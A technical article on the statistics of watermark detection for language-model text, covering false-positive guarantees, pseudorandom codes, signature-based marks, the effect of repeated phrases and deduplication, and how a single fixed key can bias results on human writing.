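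The true error is much smaller than this. The detector is most likely to raise a false alarm when it scores only the last bit of the text, which passes with probability e^(−1−λ). At λ = 128 that is about 10⁻⁵⁶, far below the limit of 2⁻¹²⁸ set by the key length. Unlike in a 1% detector, the threshold is not the main source of error in this scheme.

However, a threshold of 128 standard deviations is also hard for marked text to reach. Each bit of entropy raises the expected score by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the model's tokens have two bits of entropy each, the expected score reaches the threshold only after about 145,000 tokens, the length of a novel. Christ and colleagues' proof that detection succeeds would require even more text, about 2.3 million tokens. Encoding tokens in fewer bits would reduce both figures.

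An operator could keep the 128-bit key but set the threshold at 10 standard deviations. About 900 tokens would then be enough for detection, with a false-positive rate of about 2 in 100,000. Almost all of those false positives come from scoring only the last bit or two, so a detector that ignored very short endings would have a much lower rate.

### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. To watermark a text, the model uses a fresh codeword in place of its random numbers, so that the bits of the text tend to agree with those of the codeword. The detector then treats the text as a damaged codeword.

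The definition of a pseudorandom code has its own soundness condition, which is the part that matters for false positives. It requires that, for any fixed string, the decoder has only a negligible probability of finding a codeword. Christ and Gunn call this "a technical condition" to rule out trivial codes, such as one whose decoder accepts everything.

In their main construction, the key contains r secret parity checks. Each check covers a few positions, and a codeword has an even number of ones at those positions, apart from some deliberate noise. An unrelated text fails about half the checks. The decoder reports a codeword if fewer than (½ − r^(−1/4)) · r of the checks fail. With 10,000 checks, the limit is 4,000 failures, while unmarked text averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. By a standard inequality, the chance of so few failures is below e^(−2√r), which here is about 10⁻⁸⁷.

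This calculation treats each parity check as a fair coin toss, which isn't true of every text. A string of zeros, for example, passes every check under any key. To fix this, the key can include a random string that is added to the text before checking. If the checks are linearly independent, each one then fails with probability exactly one half, independently of the others, whatever the text. Christ and Gunn's watermark applies such a "one-time pad" to each codeword to keep the errors in the text independent of the key.

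The false-positive bound needs no cryptographic assumption. The assumption is needed to hide the watermark, and is usually that "learning parity with noise" is hard, which roughly means that nobody can feasibly tell the noisy solutions of a large system of yes-or-no equations from random bits. If it were false, outsiders might be able to recognise marked text, but text written independently of the key would be no more likely to trigger the detector. An earlier version of Christ and Gunn's paper also relied on a second assumption, which a reviewer pointed out was false for the parameters used. Christ and Gunn changed the parameters, but the error had not affected the false-positive bound, which rests on counting failed checks.

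A watermark detector has to run the decoder on many stretches of a text because the starting point of a codeword is unknown. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) adds up the error probabilities over all these runs. The number of runs is polynomial in the security parameter, and a polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible.

With these codes, the watermark can survive many scattered edits. In the older designs, the value for each token depends on the ℓ tokens before it, so a single changed word spoils about ℓ + 1 scores. Christ and Gunn estimate that such watermarks tolerate only error rates well below 1/ℓ. Their own code can in theory tolerate any fixed error rate below one half, but the length required rises steeply with the error rate. If each check covers ten positions, a codeword needs about 1,100 checks to get past the decoder's limit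 when 5% of the bits are wrong, and about 120,000 when 10% are wrong. A codeword must have at least as many bits as checks. Fixing the limit at ten standard deviations would reduce 120,000 to about 8,700, with a false-positive rate still below 10⁻²¹. Bits that the model had no freedom to choose can also be wrong, so many texts have a high error rate before anyone edits them.

### Signatures instead of scores

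A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) hide a signature in the text. The model writes an opening passage normally. The program signs a hash of it, adds error correction to the signature, and scrambles the result with a second hash of the opening. To hide each bit, the model keeps rewriting the next block of tokens until the block hashes to that bit. The detector reads the bits back from the blocks and checks the signature against the opening.

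This detector checks for a valid signature instead of comparing a score to a threshold. An unmarked text can trigger it only if the text's blocks happen to encode a valid signature for its own opening words, and anyone who found such a text without copying from the model would have forged a signature. Soundness therefore means unforgeability, which must hold even against people who have the public key and many marked texts. The guarantee doesn't cover a text that shares a sufficiently long passage with the model's output, so a text that quotes the model at length may still trigger the detector.

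The text must be long enough to hold the whole signature. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. If each block of eight tokens holds one bit, the signature takes up 4,096 tokens before error correction. Fairoze and colleagues use error correction to handle blocks that the model can't freely rewrite, such as one where "Rex" has to follow "Tyrannosaurus". They guarantee detection only if a long enough stretch of the text survives unchanged.

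### Assumptions, length and edits compared

Several later codes aim to survive edits that an opponent chooses. Golowich and Moitra (2024) allow a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, but Mazor and colleagues point out that their code needs a very large vocabulary and high-entropy text. A more recent code works with single bits, but it tolerates only a small fraction of chosen edits and relies on a new assumption about "permuted codes". Mazor and colleagues reduce the entropy required to one bit in a constant fraction of the tokens.

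| Scheme | Main assumption | What the text must provide | Edits it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Pseudorandom functions exist | Entropy of at least about 5.8λ√L bits | Any, outside one unchanged stretch with enough entropy |
| Christ and Gunn | Learning parity with noise is hard | Constant entropy per bit of text | Random changes to just under half the bits |
| Golowich and Moitra | Local weak pseudorandom functions exist | High entropy per token, large vocabulary | A constant fraction of chosen edits |
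| Mazor and colleagues | Learning parity with noise is hard | One bit of entropy in a constant fraction of tokens | Random changes to just under half the tokens |
| Fairoze and colleagues | Nobody can forge signatures | Room for a whole signature | Any, outside one long unchanged stretch |
| Abdalla and Vershynin | None | Length proportional to ln(1/δ), or more | Some substitutions, but no insertions or deletions |

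"Weak" in the third row means that the function's outputs look random only if its inputs are random. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) also builds on such functions, deriving them from parities of a few secret positions, with noise added. The replacement argument doesn't automatically work for weak functions, because the test must use inputs from a particular text, and human text isn't random. For example, a parity of secret positions is zero for an all-zero input under every key. A design based on weak functions therefore needs a separate proof of soundness.

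Soundness also limits how many edits any watermark can survive. Mazor and colleagues consider a model that writes a sequence of fair coin tosses, "Zero" or "One". An editor who changes up to half the tokens can turn its output into at least half of all possible sequences. If the detector still flags all of these, it also flags a random sequence at least half the time.

The same reasoning gives figures for smaller edits. If a detector recognises a marked sequence of 200 such tokens after any 50 substitutions, it must flag random sequences of that length with a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻¹³, the chance that a random sequence differs from a given one in at most 50 places. With 80 substitutions, the minimum rises to about 0.3%. A watermark that survives such heavy editing can have a very low false-positive rate only in longer texts or in texts that allow more freedom in the choice of tokens.

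### The hash functions in published code

Published research code often uses something simpler than a pseudorandom function. In the original code that Kirchenbauer and colleagues released for their green-list watermark, the program multiplies the key by the number of the preceding token and uses the product to seed an ordinary random number generator. The default key, 15,485,863, is in the code for anyone to read. Google's published code for SynthID-Text keeps a running 64-bit number. For each token or key, it adds the new value, multiplies the sum by a fixed constant and adds one. (The versions in commercial services may differ.)

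These functions are fast and scatter their outputs well enough for many purposes, but their designers didn't intend them to withstand a deliberate attempt to tell them from random functions. Google's arithmetic, for instance, is linear, so changing the key shifts the running number by the same amount for every context and token. The replacement argument fails at its last step with such a function. The detector might flag some text far more often than the ideal calculation predicts without contradicting any assumption, because the function is already known to be distinguishable from a random one. The false-positive rate on ordinary writing may still be close to p₀, but we can only establish that by measuring it.

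The green-list code allows a simple example of such a text. It multiplies the key by the previous token's number to choose the green list, so the list after token 0 is the same under every key. If half the vocabulary is green, a text that alternates token 0 with different words from that list has half of its pairs green under every key, and the other half are green about half the time. At 100 pairs and a threshold of z = 4, the detector would flag this text under about nine keys in ten, while the normal approximation gives a false-positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Nobody would write this text by accident, since every other token would be an exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary, but soundness has to hold for every text.

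Some simple hash functions provably give any two cells independent values over the choice of key. This pairwise independence fixes the mean and variance of the score but only weakly limits how often extreme scores occur. The best general bound on the chance of scoring at least z standard deviations above the mean is then 1/(1 + z²), or 5.9% at z = 4. To guarantee a false-positive rate of 1% with this bound, the detector would need a threshold of 9.95 standard deviations instead of 2.33.

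The remedy is to use a standard function such as AES or HMAC-SHA-256, which is fast and which cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom. The false-positive rate is then almost exactly p₀, provided that the designer calculated p₀ correctly for a random table. The usual formulas for p₀ assume that the detector never reads the same cell twice.

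## Repeated phrases are counted more than once

A scored pair always points to the same cell of the table, so it always gets the same score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text that repeatedly mentions Barack Obama. If the context is one token, the key fixes whether "Obama" is green after "Barack", and a detector that scores the phrase 20 times gets the same result each time. The first result is weak evidence about the key, and the other 19 add nothing. But the formulas for unmarked text assume that all 20 are independent, so if "Obama" is green, the repeated phrase counts as strong evidence of a watermark.

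People repeat themselves in lists, tables, computer code and legal boilerplate, and sometimes for effect. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes examples from literature, among them Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, which repeats the line "Brutus is an honourable man".

### The variance of a repetitive text

Suppose a text of T scored tokens contains n distinct pairs, and pair i occurs mᵢ times, so that the mᵢ add up to T. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the key makes pair i green and 0 if it doesn't. The number of green tokens is

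G = m₁X₁ + m₂X₂ + … + mₙXₙ.

The Xᵢ are independent, and each is 1 with probability γ. The mean of G is γT, exactly as it would be without repetition. But multiplying a random quantity by m multiplies its variance by m², so

Var(G) = γ(1 − γ)(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²).

The z-score assumes that the green-token count has a variance of γ(1 − γ)T. If the i-th distinct pair of context and token occurs mᵢ times, the z-score's actual variance on unmarked text is Σmᵢ²/T, which is 1 only if every pair occurs once. A pair that occurs 20 times adds 400 to the sum of squares, whereas 20 different pairs would add 20. Repetition also increases the variance of any other score that adds up one value per token, including the sums used for Gumbel-max and tournament sampling.

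For example, an unmarked text of 200 scored tokens might contain one pair 50 times, perhaps the marker that begins each line of a list, and 150 other pairs once each. Half the vocabulary is green, and the threshold is z = 4. The sum of the squared pair counts is 150 + 2,500 = 2,650, so the standard deviation of the green count is 25.7, compared with 7.1 if no pair were repeated.

The detector flags this text if at least 129 tokens are green. Half of all keys make the repeated pair red, so 129 of the other 150 tokens would have to be green, which practically never happens. The other half make the repeated pair green, which accounts for 50 green tokens. At least 79 of the other 150 tokens must then be green. The average is 75, and 28% of these keys reach 79. About 14% of all keys therefore flag the text, while the usual formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.003%.

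Milder repetition also raises the false-positive rate. If one pair occurs ten times in 200 tokens and the rest occur once, the rate is about 0.015%, roughly six times the exact binomial rate. If someone pastes a 100-token passage twice, so that nearly every pair occurs twice, the rate is about 0.18%, or 70 times the binomial rate.

The problem tends to grow with the length of the text. If q is the probability that two randomly chosen positions in a text of T tokens hold the same scored pair, the variance of the z-score is 1 + (T − 1)q. With q at 0.1%, the variance is 1.2 for a text of 200 tokens and 3 for one of 2,000. If the repetition is spread over many pairs, so that the z-score still roughly follows a bell curve, a detector with a threshold of z = 4 flags the shorter text with about one key in 8,000 and the longer text with about one in 100.

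### False positives on human writing

An extreme case among the Wikipedia texts that Fernandez and colleagues scored is the entry on Nesothrips, a genus of small insects. It consists of one sentence and a long list in which the same few formatting tokens recur on every line. The green-list detector, with a context of two tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary green, gave this unwatermarked text a p-value of 10⁻²¹. Under the binomial formula, that takes about 136 green tokens out of 256, where chance would give 64 on average. But if a single combination of context and next token occurred 96 times, about one key in four would make it green, and the average count under those keys would be 136.

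Ordinary prose shows a smaller effect. Kirchenbauer and co-authors measured it in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), using a green list with a context of one token. Under the bell curve, a z-score threshold of 3.09 gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For short texts, they needed a threshold closer to 4 to get that rate in practice, because the bell curve fits a small number of tokens poorly. As the texts got longer, the required threshold settled at about 3.09 if the detector ignored repeated pairs, but stayed above that level if it counted them.

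*ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) provides the most informative comparison, which covers languages other than English. Its watermark scores bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens, so that one detector can serve models with different vocabularies. The key gives each byte a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the eight bytes before it, and the detector compares the average with one half. Wang and Li scored 1,000 or 1,500 human texts from each of five collections under five keys, cutting each text to 400 characters. They ran the test twice on the same texts and keys, first counting every occurrence of a byte and the eight bytes before it, then counting each distinct pair only once. The table gives the share of results above two thresholds, for which the bell curve predicts 2.28% and 0.135%.

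| Human texts | z > 2, every occurrence | z > 2, distinct pairs | z > 3, every occurrence | z > 3, distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| English Wikipedia | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| English answers to open questions | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| Chinese web pages | 5.1% | 1.9% | 1.31% | 0.08% |
| German web pages | 4.0% | 2.1% | 0.63% | 0.08% |

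Without deduplication, the detector would have seemed nearly correct if tested only on English, but on the Chinese pages it raised almost ten times as many false alarms at z > 3 as the formula predicts. Wang and Li attribute this to frequent repeated pairs. The encoding probably contributes, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes. Eight bytes of context therefore cover fewer than three characters, and a 400-character text has about 1,200 bytes in which pairs can recur.

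The gap is even wider at z > 4, where the formula predicts 0.003%. When every occurrence was counted, 36 of the 7,500 Chinese results (0.48%) exceeded this threshold, but none did after deduplication. The Chinese scores had a standard deviation of 1.33 instead of the expected 1. If all the documents had been equally repetitive, this would have put only about 0.13% of results above 4, so a minority of very repetitive pages probably caused most of these false alarms. An average over many documents can therefore understate the risk to someone whose document is mostly a list.

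### Scoring each pair once

The usual remedy is deduplication, in which the detector scores each pair only the first time it occurs. The detector must also leave repeats out of the token count T, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues specify, or the expected number of green tokens will be too high.

In the example with the list marker, the detector now scores 151 pairs instead of 200 tokens, and at least 101 of them must be green for z to exceed 4. It flags the text under about one key in 50,000, down from one in seven. Each remaining pair uses a different cell of the table, so the formulas for unmarked text apply again, regardless of the text's content or how repetitive it was.

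This allows detectors to have an exact false-positive rate at every text length. Wang and Li prove such a result for ByteMark's average. *ClockMark* (2026) describes a detector that uses a key to convert each distinct pair into a list of b random numbers drawn from bell curves. It adds the lists together, divides by the square root of the number of pairs and measures the length of the resulting list as a vector. For any fixed text with at least one pair, the squared vector length follows a chi-squared distribution with b degrees of freedom. The threshold therefore depends only on b and the chosen false-positive rate, not on the length of the text.

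A detector could instead keep the repeats and divide by the correct standard deviation. Wang and Li point out that correcting the standard deviation doesn't make the score follow a bell curve. In the list-marker example, the green count clusters around either 75 or 125, depending on the colour of the repeated pair. With the corrected standard deviation of 25.7, a 200-token text would need 203 green tokens to reach z = 4, so the detector could never flag it.

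Scoring the text again under fresh keys, as Kuditipudi and colleagues do, gives valid p-values even with repeats. But it cannot restore the sensitivity that the extra weight on one pair destroys. Wang and Li show this for a watermark that raises the average score of every distinct pair by the same amount. Measured in standard deviations, the expected score with repeats is at most equal to the expected score without them, and the two are equal only if all pairs occur equally often. For 150 single pairs and one that occurs 50 times, the ratio is

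200 / √(151 × 2,650) = 0.32,

so counting the repeats throws away about two thirds of the signal.

### Skipping contexts and lengthening them

Fernandez and colleagues tried two versions of deduplication. The stricter one scores a token only if its context is new. The other scores a token if the combination of context and token is new. Suppose the context is one token and a text contains "the" before twelve different nouns. The stricter rule scores only the first noun, while the other scores all twelve. They preferred the second rule because it leaves more tokens to score, so the detector catches more marked text.

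The strict rule would be useless for watermarks that use no context. Every token then has the same empty context, so the detector would score only one token in the whole text. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) describes such a watermark, Unigram-Watermark, which uses one green list everywhere. Its alternative detector, "Unique", scores each distinct token once, so a frequent word such as "the" has the same weight as a word that appears once. In tests with several randomly drawn green lists, its false-positive rates were close to the theoretical ones.

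A longer context reduces repetition. "Obama" follows "Barack" in many sentences, but the four tokens before "Obama" will often differ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed both a longer context and deduplication, which they considered the better remedy. A longer context helps little when a long passage recurs word for word. With a context of c tokens, a repeated phrase of L tokens still produces L − c repeated pairs, as long as L is greater than c. If someone pastes a 100-token passage twice, a context of four tokens still leaves 96 repeated pairs.

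How often contexts recur depends heavily on the kind of text. *TextSeal2* (2026) reports that only 2.3% of positions in long prose answers from one model were the second occurrence of a context. The share was 11% in code and between 16% and 34% in thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. These texts all came from models, so the figures for human writing may differ. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) concludes that longer contexts help little with repetitive content. Longer contexts also make the watermark easier to remove, though harder to forge.

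A detector loses little by ignoring repeats in prose. *TextSeal2* compared watermarks on the long answers, including one that used each context only once. All of them were detectable in 98% to 100% of cases within 256 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The loss is probably larger in code, which contains more repeats and usually leaves the model less freedom in choosing tokens.

### Dependence after deduplication

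Two different tokens can still share a context. Cai and colleagues therefore group the positions of a text at two levels. Positions with the same context form a block, and positions within a block that also have the same token form a sub-block. All the scores in a sub-block are identical. Scores from different blocks are independent, because they come from different rows of the table. Whether the sub-blocks within one block are independent of each other depends on the watermark. Cai and colleagues call the smallest groups that are independent of all the others "minimal units".

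For Gumbel-max, the minimal units are the sub-blocks. Each token has its own random number in every row of the table, so the score of "ferry" after "the" is independent of the score of "harbour" after "the". Counting each distinct pair of context and token once is therefore enough to make the scores independent. The same applies to tournament sampling if every token has its own g-values.

A green-list detector can ignore the slight dependence between tokens that share a list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the dependence between 40 different words that follow "the" lowers the variance of their combined score by less than 0.1%. Skipping repeated contexts to avoid this would discard useful evidence.

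The inverse-transform watermark from Kuditipudi and colleagues behaves differently. In the version that Cai and colleagues study, the key and context produce a random number U between 0 and 1 and a random ordering of the vocabulary. The model lays the token probabilities end to end in that order and picks the token whose segment contains U. The detector rescales the token's position in the ordering to between 0 and 1 and measures its distance from U, and a short distance suggests a watermark.

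All tokens that follow the same context share the same U. If U is 0.5, no token's distance from it can exceed 0.5, but if U is 0.02, the distance can be as large as 0.98. The distances of two different tokens in one block are therefore correlated even in unmarked text, with a correlation of 0.1 for a large vocabulary. If 20 of a text's 200 distinct pairs begin with "the" and each of the others has a unique context, the variance of the total is 19% higher than it would be if the distances were independent. A threshold set with the bell curve for a 1% false-positive rate would then have a true rate of about 1.6%. The minimal unit for this watermark is the whole block, so the detector has to either skip repeated contexts or calculate its threshold from the joint distribution of the scores in each block.

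Some designs also create duplicates when no phrase is repeated in the text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* describes several ways of turning a context into a seed, the number from which the program generates the green list. "Additive" adds up the context tokens' numbers, so contexts with the same tokens in a different order have the same seed. "Skip" uses only the first token of the context. With a context of four tokens, the last word of "the old ferry left late" and the last word of "the last train left late" have the same colour under every key, because both colours depend only on "the" and "late". "Min" computes a keyed number for each context token and uses the smallest, so overlapping contexts often share a seed.

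These methods help a watermark survive edits, but a detector that compares whole phrases would count "late" twice in the ferry and train example. To get independent scores, it has to compare the seed and token that determine each score. Deduplication also only deals with repetition within one document. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) cautions that deduplication may not be enough on its own, because language favours some phrases and the same ones appear in many texts.

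### Why discarding scores can improve detection

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested that ignoring repeated phrases could make a detector more sensitive, even if they make up a quarter of the text. A repeated phrase usually has low entropy, meaning the model had little freedom in choosing its words, so the key had little influence on them. Leaving out the repeats therefore raises the share of green tokens among those that remain.

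In the example with 150 single pairs and one pair occurring 50 times, deduplication can nearly double the detection rate. Suppose the text is marked and each single pair is green with probability 75%. The repeated pair is a fixed formatting sequence that the watermark cannot influence, so it is green under half of all keys. To hold the false-positive rate at 1 in 50,000, a detector that counts every occurrence needs at least 150 green tokens out of 200. It almost always reaches that threshold if the repeated pair is green and never does if the pair is red, so it detects the watermark about 50% of the time. At the same false-positive rate, the deduplicating detector needs 101 green pairs out of 151 and succeeds about 99% of the time.

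Cai and colleagues give a more general justification. They look for the score that detects best in the worst case, assuming only that the model's most likely token never has a probability above 1 − Δ. For Gumbel-max, the best score for a minimal unit uses its single keyed number u, however often the pair occurs. The number of occurrences k affects at most the weight of that score. When Δ is small and k is at least 2, the best score is

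[kΔ / ((k − 1)(1 − Δ))] · ln u,

provided that k is no larger than the vocabulary. The weight falls as k rises. A pair that occurs 50 times gets about half the weight of one that occurs twice, whereas a detector that counts every occurrence would give it 25 times the weight. When Δ is large, the best score doesn't depend on k at all. In an intermediate range, the theory gives no simple formula.

To test the theory, Cai and colleagues simulated sequences in which 15% to 20% of the data was repeated. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the existing tests flagged about 3% of unmarked sequences when they counted the repeats. After deduplication, they flagged close to 1% and missed about as many marked sequences as before, sometimes fewer. This comparison somewhat favors deduplication, because Cai and colleagues extended the sequences to replace the removed repeats. A detector that receives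 a finished document cannot do this, so it has fewer scores to work with.

They also tested the detectors on 2,000 human news texts and on marked text from a small open model, OPT-1.3B, again making sure that each marked text had at least 300 distinct scores. Most false-positive rates were between 0.6% and 1.4%, about the spread expected by chance if the true rate is 1%. The new scores missed fewer marked texts than the older ones when the detector estimated Δ separately for each minimal unit, even though the estimates were rough. The detector made them by running OPT-1.3B on the text without the original prompt.

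## One fixed key used on all human writing

A detector that counts each pair once and uses an exact formula can still flag more human writing than its stated rate. The formula gives the average rate over randomly drawn keys, but an operator draws one key and uses it on everyone's writing. If that key happens to give ordinary English high scores, the same bias affects every document.

### Three guarantees

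A chart with a row for every possible key and a column for every human text shows how the three guarantees differ. A cell is marked if its key flags its text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the per-text guarantee limits marked cells to 1% of each column, the average-over-keys guarantee to 1% of the whole chart, and the fixed-key guarantee to 1% of the row for the operator's key.

In symbols, let F(k) be the share of some body of unmarked text that key k flags at level α. The guarantees are then:

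- per-text: a random key flags x with probability at most α, for every text x
- average-over-keys: the mean of F(k) over all keys is at most α
- fixed-key: F(k) is at most α for the key in use

If every column or every row of the chart stays within 1%, so does the whole chart. But the whole chart can average 1% while some columns or rows exceed it. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* gives the example of a watermark for which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate meets the 1% guarantee, but an operator who draws one of the bad keys gets a rate of 10%.

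The per-text guarantee doesn't prevent a fixed key from flagging most human texts. *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) describes a deliberately naive detector that uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into a hundred classes and flags a text if its last token is in the first class. The guarantee holds because each text has a 1% chance of being flagged over the random choice of key. But most texts end with a full stop, so the one key in a hundred that puts the full stop in the first class flags most human texts.

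The opposite failure can also happen. In AutoMark, AI agents invent watermarks and submit them to automatic tests. One agent combined a watermark test with a classifier trained to recognise AI prose, and tuned the thresholds so that at most 1% of human texts would trigger the detector. The combination flagged 31% of a set of unwatermarked chatbot replies. The classifier doesn't use the key, so it flags the same replies under every key, and those replies' columns in the chart are full of marks.

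An exact test can hardly guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every fixed key. If each text has exactly a 1% chance of being flagged under a random key, the average rate over keys is exactly 1%, so some keys must exceed 1% unless all keys have the same rate. The practical concern is how many keys exceed 1% and by how much.

### How human writing lines up with a key

Suppose a green-list watermark uses a context of one token. Nearly every long English document contains "of the", "in the" and "it is". The key determines whether "the" is green after "of", and this is the same for every writer. If a key makes most of these common pairs green, almost every document gets a slightly higher detection score. Deduplication removes repeated pairs within a document, but not the effect of pairs that many documents share.

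*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* describes this with an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results:

score = Σ a(c) · b(c), summed over all possible pairs c.

The list a depends only on the key, and the list b depends only on the text. For a green list that covers half the vocabulary, a(c) is +1 if the key makes pair c green and −1 if it makes it red. A text with T distinct pairs has b(c) = 1/√T for each pair it contains and 0 for all others. The sum is then the usual z-score.

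If the key is fixed and the score is averaged over all human texts, the list a stays the same, but each b(c) becomes proportional to the share of texts that contain the pair. Common pairs therefore have large entries, and rare pairs have entries near zero. A key that makes many of the common pairs green has an average score above zero on human writing. Other keys have an average below zero, and these averages cancel out over all keys.

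The same formula gives the typical size of this shift. The variance of the average score across keys is the average number of pairs that two randomly chosen texts share, divided by T. If each text has 1,000 distinct pairs and two texts typically share 20, the variance is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. A typical unlucky key therefore raises human scores by only 0.14, but small shifts matter because false positives come from the far end of the curve. If the scores follow bell curves and the threshold is set at 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate, about 43% of keys have a rate above 1% and about 10% have a rate above 1.5%. The worst key in a thousand has a rate of about 2.8%.

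If two texts share only one pair in 1,000 on average, practically no key has a false-positive rate above 1.5%. A longer context makes shared pairs this rare in ordinary prose, because few sequences of five tokens recur in unrelated documents.

### An experiment with 1,000 keys

For *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, researchers at Columbia and Carnegie Mellon drew 1,000 random keys for each of several watermarks and measured each key's false-positive rate separately. They took 10,000 documents from each of 11 text collections and ran the detectors on the first 1,000 tokens of each document, with a target rate of 1%. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection. A key with a true rate of 1% would flag about 100 of the 10,000 documents, give or take 10, so it would flag more than 150 by chance only about once in a million times.

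TextSeal is a form of Gumbel-max sampling that switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt can produce different answers. GaussMark adds small random numbers to some of the model's weights, and these numbers are the key. Its detector calculates which change in the weights would make the text more likely and measures how closely that change matches the key. The table below gives the percentage of bad keys for eight of the 11 collections. SynthID-Base in the table is tournament sampling with the simple mean score.

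| Unmarked text | Green list | Gumbel-max | TextSeal | GaussMark | SynthID-Base | textGrain (rebuilt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 9.6 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia | 9.4 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| European Parliament | 5.9 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Legal texts | 11.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Technical chat logs | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
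| Company emails | 7.9 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Python code | 7.5 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Web pages on one topic | 13.7 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

For every watermark and collection, the average false-positive rate over all 1,000 keys was between 0.84% and 1.00%. The average-over-keys guarantee therefore held throughout, even where one key in seven was bad. Repetition within documents cannot explain the green-list results either, because that detector used the exact binomial formula and scored only distinct pairs.

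GaussMark is the clearest evidence that a detector can have bad keys even when its formula is correct. For any fixed text, its score follows an exact bell curve over the random choice of key, with no assumption about repeated phrases. It still had the highest share of bad keys in the experiment, 17.1% on the chat logs. Human texts apparently pull the model's weights in similar directions, and some keys happen to point the same way.

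Bad keys also occur at a target false-positive rate of 5%, where up to 11.9% of green-list keys and 14.0% of GaussMark keys had rates above 7.5%, compared with at most 1.2% for SynthID-Base and textGrain. They appeared at every text length the researchers tested.

Fernandez and colleagues combined a million results from ten keys, so they tested something close to the average false-positive rate over keys. A pooled test like this cannot reveal whether one of the ten keys had a higher rate than the others.

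### Longer contexts and copied passages

SynthID-Base and textGrain both use four tokens of context, while the green list, Gumbel-max and TextSeal use one. To test whether this explains the difference, the researchers ran simplified green-list and Gumbel-max detectors with both context lengths. On the C4 web pages, increasing the context from one token to four reduced the share of bad keys from 11.8% to zero for green lists and from 10.4% to zero for Gumbel-max.

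With one token of context, a key that did badly on one collection tended to do badly on others. The average correlation between a key's false-positive rates on two collections was 0.34 for green lists and 0.33 for Gumbel-max. With four tokens of context, it was practically zero. With one token of context, collections that shared more four-token sequences also shared more bad keys, as one would expect if shared phrases were the cause.

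Code was an exception. Four tokens of context only reduced its share of bad keys from 8.1% to 1.6% for green lists and from 11.0% to 2.7% for Gumbel-max. Many programs begin with the same licence notice or follow the same template, so long stretches recur word for word in unrelated files. The web pages on one topic had the same problem.

A few copied passages are enough to produce such results. Suppose one file in ten begins with the same licence notice, which accounts for 200 of the file's 1,000 pairs. Under most keys the notice hardly matters, but under about 2% of keys it contains so many green tokens that the detector flags at least 6% of the files with the notice, compared with 1% of the other files. The overall rate is then at least 1.5%, and most of the excess falls on programmers who use that licence. A key can therefore have a low average rate but a much higher rate for people whose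 writing shares a standard passage.

With 10,000 texts per collection, the experiment can identify keys with a false-positive rate of 1.5% but gives little information about much lower rates, such as one in 100,000. The collections are public and may differ from what people submit to a real detector. OpenAI has not released its textGrain detector, so the researchers rebuilt it from the company's technical report and may have missed details. They also drew their own keys, so the results give the odds of drawing a bad key but not the false-positive rates of the keys that OpenAI and Google use.

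### Tests with a single key

Most developers test only one or a few keys. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) at least reports the results for a single key alongside the formula's predictions. The watermark hides a message, such as a user number, as the slope and intercept of a straight line.

The method divides the text into blocks of n tokens and turns each block into a point. The key and the token before the block determine the point's x-coordinate. The colours of the n tokens, read as ones and zeros, give its y-coordinate. In marked text, the model favours colours that put the points on the chosen line. The detector looks for the line through the most points and declares a watermark if that line has at least τ of them. With N random points, the probability of this is at most

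C(N, τ) · 2^(−n(τ − 2)).

Janas and colleagues tested the formula on 208 tokens from each of 6,791 human answers to questions. They drew one key for each block length and used it for all the answers. The table converts their rates into numbers of texts.

| Tokens per block | Points needed | False positives allowed by the bound | False positives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 26.6 | 35 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.4 | 2 |
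| 10 | 4 | 31.4 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| 16 | 3 | 29.6 | 31 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.001 | 0 |

The count exceeds the bound in seven of the eight rows, but most of these excesses are weak evidence against the formula. The difference between 32 texts and a bound of 31.4 is negligible, and even 35 texts against a bound of 26.6 could be chance. The strongest evidence is the single text with five points on a line at 12 tokens per block. If the formula were right, a test of this size would find such a text about once in 1,600 attempts.

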